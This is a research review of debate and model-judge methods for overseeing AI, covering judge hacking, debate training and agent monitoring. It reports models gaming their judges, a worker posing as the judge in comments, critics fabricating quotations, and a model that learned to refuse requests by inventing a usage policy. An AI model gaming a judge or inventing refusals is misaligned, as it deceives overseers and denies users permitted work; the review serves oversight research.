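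Across eight pairings of models, cooperating debaters beat competing ones by 3 to 44 points of F1 on GPT-4's answers. The effect of cooperation compared with the better of the two models working alone ranged from almost nothing to a gain of about five points. Most of the difference between cooperating and competing debaters therefore comes from how badly the competing ones did. ColMAD also changed several instructions at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from cooperation itself.

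The argument for competition is that it gives one model a reason to expose the other's faults. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward because two models could then agree on a falsehood. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that adding an opponent during training makes the judge harder to fool. Chen and colleagues prove that cooperation does at least as well as competition, but their proof compares debaters who seek the truth with dishonest ones. A team that doesn't trust its models can't assume that prompting them to seek the truth will make them do so. Chen and colleagues also warn of "degenerated collaboration", in which a strong model accepts a weaker one's mistakes.

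*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which models work together to find where they disagree and examine the evidence, then either reach agreement or isolate the point that divides them. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Cooperation seems the better choice when models are trying to help and make honest mistakes, but it offers little protection if one of them is hiding a fault.

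In one commercial system, debate between models caught more errors but also flagged more correct answers. Scale, which supplies training data for AI models, has two models solve a problem separately and debate if they disagree with each other or with a human expert's answer. A third model then decides. On one set of expert problems, debate caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. But the share of correct answers flagged rose by an average of 29 percentage points across Scale's tests. If 90 of 1,000 answers were wrong and both figures applied, debate would catch about 53 more errors and flag about 264 more correct answers. Scale considers this worthwhile because it cares most about keeping bad data from customers.

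### Debating what an agent did

Few experiments have tested debate on agents' runs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and any ranking of oversight methods for agents in production as premature. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses an agent's social science research project as its motivating example, but it is also theoretical.

An exception is *No One Monitor Fits All*, from a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It compared five models, each using five strategies to look for misbehaviour in two kinds of agent task. The strategies included reading the transcript directly, interrogation and debate. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a bad run gets a higher suspicion score than a good one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. METR's 96% figure for reward hacking uses the same measure.

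No strategy was best for every model. GPT-5 needed only to read the transcript. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 with blind debate, in which the judge reads the debaters' arguments but not the transcript. It had plenty of room to improve, since the maximum AUC is 1 and its score from direct reading was therefore at most 0.69. GPT-4o-mini gained less from every strategy, which suggests that adding a debate may not make a very cheap checker reliable.

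Blind debate also had the highest average across all five models. In the experiments on stories, by contrast, judges did best when they could read the text themselves. One difference is that a transcript can contain the agent's own justification for what it did, while a story doesn't defend either answer. The study found that this reasoning could mislead judges on the reward hacking tasks. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, from another 2026 workshop, likewise found that monitors often do better with less information about the agent's reasoning and actions. However, a blind judge can't notice anything that both debaters leave out.

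### When a few checks make the judge worse

In an experiment from April 2026, letting a blind judge verify a few claims made it less accurate. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented countries, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy. One copy argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Only the debaters could read the page of facts about the countries, but the judge could ask another model a limited number of times whether the page supported a particular statement.

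The table shows how often the wrong side won:

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except those in the last column, which come from only 39. For the larger judge, the increase from 6 wrong verdicts to 28 with a single check is too large to be due to chance. The smaller judge's results are less clear.

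One of two problems was that the judge sometimes checked a broadly true statement from the honest side, and the model answering the judge's question said it was false. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The page recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the model should have replied "not addressed", but it answered "no". The judge then lost confidence in the honest side. This explained about 60% of the cases in which checking changed the larger judge's verdict from right to wrong.

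In the other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side and treated it as support for that side's conclusion. This mistake accounted for about 80% of such reversals for the smaller judge. Using a more careful model to answer the questions would reduce the first problem but not this one.

The judge chose what to check, whereas in the theoretical protocols the opponent directs the judge to the disputed step. This difference would matter in a debate about the astropy run, where the agent's defender could truthfully say that the agent's script ran without errors. A judge that used its only check to confirm this would not learn whether the agent had run the project's own tests. Letting the accuser choose the check would probably work better, if the answer came from the transcript or a program rather than another fallible model.

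### Why an agent's run is harder to debate than a question

Debates about a question usually start with two competing answers, but a debate about an agent's conduct starts with a long transcript and no particular claim to dispute. The accuser needs only one bad step to show that the agent misbehaved, while the defender may have to justify hundreds. If the accuser has to argue that every run is bad, it will also find something to criticise in good ones. Requiring it to name one step and the rule that step broke would give the debaters a specific claim to debate, but the judge's verdict would not cover the rest of the run.

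More than one accusation may also be reasonable for the same failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark for labelling a single step as the cause of each failure, since the choice of step depends on what the observer thinks the agents should have done. If the astropy fix were wrong, one reviewer might blame the diagnosis, another the narrow test script, and a third the decision to submit without running the project's tests. All three could be right, so a judge that had to pick one would lose useful information.

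Debate costs more when the transcript is long. If three models each read a 150,000-token transcript in three rounds, they read 1.35 million tokens, not counting their own arguments. Long transcripts also make context overflow more likely, a problem Ferreira and colleagues found even with short questions.

An agent has already acted by the time anyone debates its transcript. A verdict can still stop a merge or lead to an investigation, but it can't restore a deleted database. *Interactive Monitoring* (2026) instead tests monitors that question or interrupt an agent while it works. In one condition, the agent is told to expect questions but is never asked any. In another, it gets only a generic question, and in a third, it can be stopped but not questioned. Comparing these can separate the effect of a well-chosen question from the effect of expecting to be questioned.

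## Training models by debate, and how judges get exploited

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. In training, each verdict also changes the worker, whereas the experiments so far left the models unchanged after the verdict.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries the same problem several times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. If the problem has a known answer, a program can give the score. Most work has no answer key, so developers may use a model as the judge instead. The model being trained then learns to produce whatever the judge accepts, whether or not it is right.

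Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models this way on school arithmetic. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. After 57 training steps, a worker with 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B) correctly found that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but gave the total as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7B Qwen model, scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

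Any judge occasionally accepts a wrong answer, but training a worker against a judge makes this more common, even if the judge doesn't change. This is called judge hacking. When a 0.5B worker trained against a 3B judge for 150 steps, the share of the worker's answers on new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1B judge from another model family, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

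The answers that fooled the judges mostly looked like ordinary work. In a sample of 220, the most common fault was a wrong plan for solving the problem (127), followed by arithmetic errors (54). As a control, Wang trained both workers with rewards based on the true answers. The 1.5B worker's accuracy on new problems rose by about five percentage points, so the judge's reward had held it back. The 0.5B worker showed no clear gain with either reward.

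Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4B model on its own judgments of its answers. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%, which Zhou kept low on purpose by suppressing the model's reasoning. Its wrong answers also became more convincing to judges from other model families. Even when three judges from different families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

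Zhou gives a formula for how far a judge can overstate a worker's accuracy. If the worker is right a share a of the time, and the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, the overstatement is

(1 − a) × f − a × m,

which can't exceed 1 − a. A worker that is right 84% of the time leaves room for at most 16 points, and Zhou measured about 9. The worker that was right 21% of the time before training left room for 79, and Zhou measured 74. Judge hacking therefore has the most room on tasks where the worker usually fails, which are often the ones a developer most wants to train on.

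Zhou found that, for these problems, making the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the worker's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. Just telling the judge to recompute the answer left the figure at 72%. A judge that has committed to an answer accepts a wrong one only if it has independently made the same mistake. However, this defence requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that it can match exactly. Neither condition would hold for a weak judge reviewing a long code change.

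On open-ended tasks, even a judge that reasons before giving a score can reward bizarre behaviour. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8B Llama model using scores from a 4B judge of this kind. The Llama model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a note that the refusal was appropriate. The much larger model that had supplied the judge's training data also gave these refusals high scores. On a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

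### Adding a critic to the training

A critic could help by pointing out errors the judge would otherwise miss. The first attempts to train debaters, in 2023, did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain of about four percentage points on reading questions. In both studies the debaters argued for assigned answers, so the results don't show whether debate training improves a worker's own answers.

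*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, tests this on competition mathematics. The worker is a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen throughout. A training debate works as follows:

1. The worker reads a problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique. The limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
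3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The worker's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes that it wins, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six votes go to the worker, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic that exceeds the word limit loses some of its reward.
5. Training updates the model using its results in both roles.

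The researchers use the true answers only to measure progress, not to set these rewards. After training, a developer would keep only the worker's first answer from the debate. In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the worker's solutions improve.

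To track judge hacking, they use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The invented checker in the first section, which passed 72 of 80 good fixes and 5 of 20 bad ones, has an MCC of 0.62. If a worker learned to get 15 of the 20 bad fixes past it, the MCC would drop to 0.18. Accuracy would fall only from 87% to 77%, so the problem would be much harder to notice from accuracy alone.

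The researchers compared debate with two other rewards, the same judge without a critic and the true answers. The accuracy figures are for problems that the worker had not trained on:

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declines |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Holds |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

At its peak, debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The fall in accuracy after the peak matters more. Training has to stop at the right moment, which is hard for a developer who has no answer key and can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

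Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the rewards rose. The worker learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the worker didn't develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

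The two-point lead is based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with true answers. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The debate runs also trained more slowly, which may explain some of the delay in judge hacking. Their learning rate was a quarter as high, and only half of each batch trained the worker to solve problems. But the debate runs levelled off about 40% of the way through and stayed there, so they weren't simply too slow to reach the point where accuracy falls.

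The critic also seems to need training alongside the worker, because in preliminary runs a fixed critic gave no better results than no critic. Two methods without a critic did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, and the worker learned to exploit the judge faster. In the other, the worker had to write short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

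### What the critic learned

The critic's usual prompt told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the worker led to the same behaviour. The critic raised some real problems, such as a skipped step or an unjustified claim, but also quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

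The word limits were essential. In early runs without them, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The worker's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

But a 150-word limit also restricts honest criticism. A subtle error in a proof may take more words than that to explain, and a fault in a large code change could take many more. Even in the runs with this limit, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, though the worker's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers haven't found a way to allow fuller critiques without also allowing more persuasion.

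The experiments also included a weaker judge, with its reasoning switched off and its verdict limited to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the worker learned to exploit this judge even faster than the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the worker rebut the critique helped further. With both, training against the weaker judge reached almost the same accuracy as training against the standard judge with a critique alone. The standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, presumably because the critique already kept its verdicts stable.

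The arguments were poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by making up quotations from the worker's solution or falsely claiming that the worker had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. In the rebuttals, the worker answered with bold text, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal. The protocol can apparently improve the worker's answers even if a person wouldn't want to rely on the debate it produces.

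In another test, the prompt told the worker to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and sometimes revealed the instruction with lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the prompt, and accuracy reached roughly its usual peak. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout, because this still won votes. The researchers call this a mild test. A model that already had its own reasons to deceive might behave differently, and two such models could collude. The researchers hope to train models by debate before either problem arises.

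A further experiment suggests that the judge was the main obstacle. The researchers kept the worker fixed and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic became good at saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may be too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may change its verdict too rarely.

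### A critic that rejected everything

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a similar experiment from 2026 that had a less reassuring result. The debaters were copies of a 30B Qwen model, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the harder levels of the MATH benchmark. The worker's accuracy rose during training and ended between the results for a judge alone and for true answers. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and after about 50 steps the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in its final turn, when the worker could no longer reply.

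The worker kept improving while the judge got worse because training compares attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between their rewards matter. If the judge accepts 6% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, a correct solution still gets a higher reward on average, and the worker learns to write correct ones. The worker would stop learning this if the critic became equally persuasive against correct and wrong solutions. The published curves come from a single run of each version, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the change in the critic's behaviour, which appeared with two different judges.

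The Google DeepMind researchers think the results differed mainly because of the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions before training, so the experimenters had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Gemini's problems were harder, and it still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions to them, so it could win more debates by getting better at mathematics.

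That may be part of the explanation, but critique length could matter just as much. A 768-token critique has nearly 600 words, about four times the longest Google DeepMind allowed. When Google DeepMind set no limit, its critic also overpowered the judge, on the kind of hard problem that is supposed to prevent this. Neither team has tested difficulty and length separately.

Such failures may occur even when the rewards match a theorem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report that the incentives still went wrong when they trained models on prover-estimator debate with rewards designed to fit the theory.

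### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, used best-of-N selection instead. The worker writes many solutions, N of them are drawn at random, and the one the judge scores highest is selected. In a pool of 50 solutions, a single draw has a 10% chance of being among the five the judge scores highest. The chance that the selected solution is among those five rises to 65% with N = 10 and 88% with N = 20. Increasing N therefore mimics more training against the judge without changing the model.

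The critic can go through the same selection process. It writes 50 critiques of each solution, which are selected for how much they lower the judge's score. The worker's solutions are then selected for how well they hold up against those critiques. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question takes more than 52,000 model calls and costs about $500.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judges were weaker open models. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the scores but lowered accuracy, so judge hacking occurred without any training. When the judge also read a critique, accuracy rose. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, but lowered it on proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

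An ordinary prompted critique gave nearly all the benefit, and selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that fixed critics didn't help. But picking the best of ten or twenty answers gives much less chance to exploit a judge than a long training run does, and a trained worker can learn a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. So a fixed critic may be good enough until the worker learns to evade it.

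The study covers only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment says it can't rule out a small benefit from better critiques. The debaters also couldn't reason privately, so the critic often listed several errors that didn't exist before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

### Training the judge as well

All of these experiments kept the judge fixed while the worker learned. An earlier method trains both. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller one could check. They call the large model the prover and the small one the verifier, which correspond to the worker and the judge here. The task was school mathematics, and each round had two stages:

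1. The judge trains on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, with the correct labels.
2. The worker trains against this judge in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for right answers that convince the judge, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong answers that convince it.

The sneaky solutions from each round helped train the next judge. Over several rounds, sneaky solutions became harder to write and their mistakes became subtler. The helpful solutions became more accurate and stayed readable.

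People also judged solutions, with 45 seconds for each one. As training went on, they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, so writing for a small model seems to help human readers too. They got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

Training only for correct answers gave higher accuracy, but the solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. The researchers call the accuracy lost by keeping solutions easy to check a "legibility tax". A more serious limitation is that both stages need the true answers, so the method can't directly replace a judge on tasks without true answers.

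The judge's size also mattered. The method worked with judges that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the worker's training compute. Training became unstable when the judge had a ten-thousandth. A judge as large as the worker stopped getting harder to fool, perhaps because the worker was similar enough to predict its mistakes easily. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poor training settings might also explain the failures at both extremes.

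### Is it the judge or the gap?

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge easy to exploit. Some think it depends on how much weaker the judge is than the worker, while others think it depends mainly on how good the judge is. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the worker, and Engels's model of oversight suggests the same. Google DeepMind's results with a weakened judge don't show which view is right, because switching off the judge's reasoning made it a worse judge and also put it further behind the worker.

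Wang tried to separate the two by testing 12 pairs of workers and judges, chosen so that some pairs had a similar gap but different judges. Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of right answers at the start, then measured how many wrong answers the judge came to accept. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% later, its "fooled fraction" is 50%, because it has gone halfway from 20% to 100%.

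The table gives seven of the pairs, with each judge's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones before training.

| Judge | Worker | Judge's AUC | Steps to a fooled fraction of 50% | Average fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 19 | 98% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 26 | 82% |
| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 37 | 65% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 192 (estimate) | 37% |
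| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 90 | 41% |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 44 | 67% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 25 | 85% |

The most informative comparison is between the 3B judge with the 0.5B worker and the 7B Qwen judge with the 1.5B worker. The first judge is about six times the size of its worker and the second about five times, yet the first judge's worker reached the 50% mark 3.5 times sooner, and the first judge's fooled fraction ended up twice as high. Relative size alone therefore doesn't determine how long a judge resists being fooled. A second comparison of this kind, also chosen in advance, gave the same result.

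Across all 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC tended to end up with lower fooled fractions (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the gap and the fooled fraction was weaker, at −0.30, and could be due to chance. But 12 pairs are too few to show that the judge's AUC predicts the fooled fraction better than the gap does. The judge's size alone is a poor guide, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 37%, 67% and 85% with the same worker.

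These results provide little evidence about the case that worries Google DeepMind, because the judge was at least as large as the worker in 11 of the 12 pairs. The exception was a 0.6B judge with a 1.5B worker, but the two solved about the same share of problems. The gap had no visible effect in that pair, but the larger judge that Wang used for comparison already had a fooled fraction of about 97%, so the smaller judge could hardly have done worse. All the judges had 8 billion parameters or fewer, answered yes or no without reasoning, and checked school arithmetic. Judge quality may well matter most while the judge is ahead of the worker, and the gap between them may become important once the worker overtakes the judge.

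A judge's average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a checker's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Simulated checkers with random errors did as well as or better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy. This fits the concern in debate theory that a judge's predictable mistakes are more dangerous than its random ones.

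Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a third explanation, which involves both models. A worker can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so they multiply the two rates. If a worker uses a trick in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the trick earns 12 rewards per 1,000 answers. If the worker uses another trick in only 0.1% of its answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, that trick earns about one. The worker should learn the first trick sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

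In the 12 main runs where a worker learned to exploit the judge, the first trick to take hold was always the one with the highest product. It was the trick with the highest acceptance rate in only six of them. The researchers had planted the tricks in the workers' earlier training because the workers rarely produced them on their own. A developer could calculate the product before training, but only for tricks somebody has already thought of. The product also predicts only the first trick, and in several runs the worker later switched to another that the judge accepted more often.
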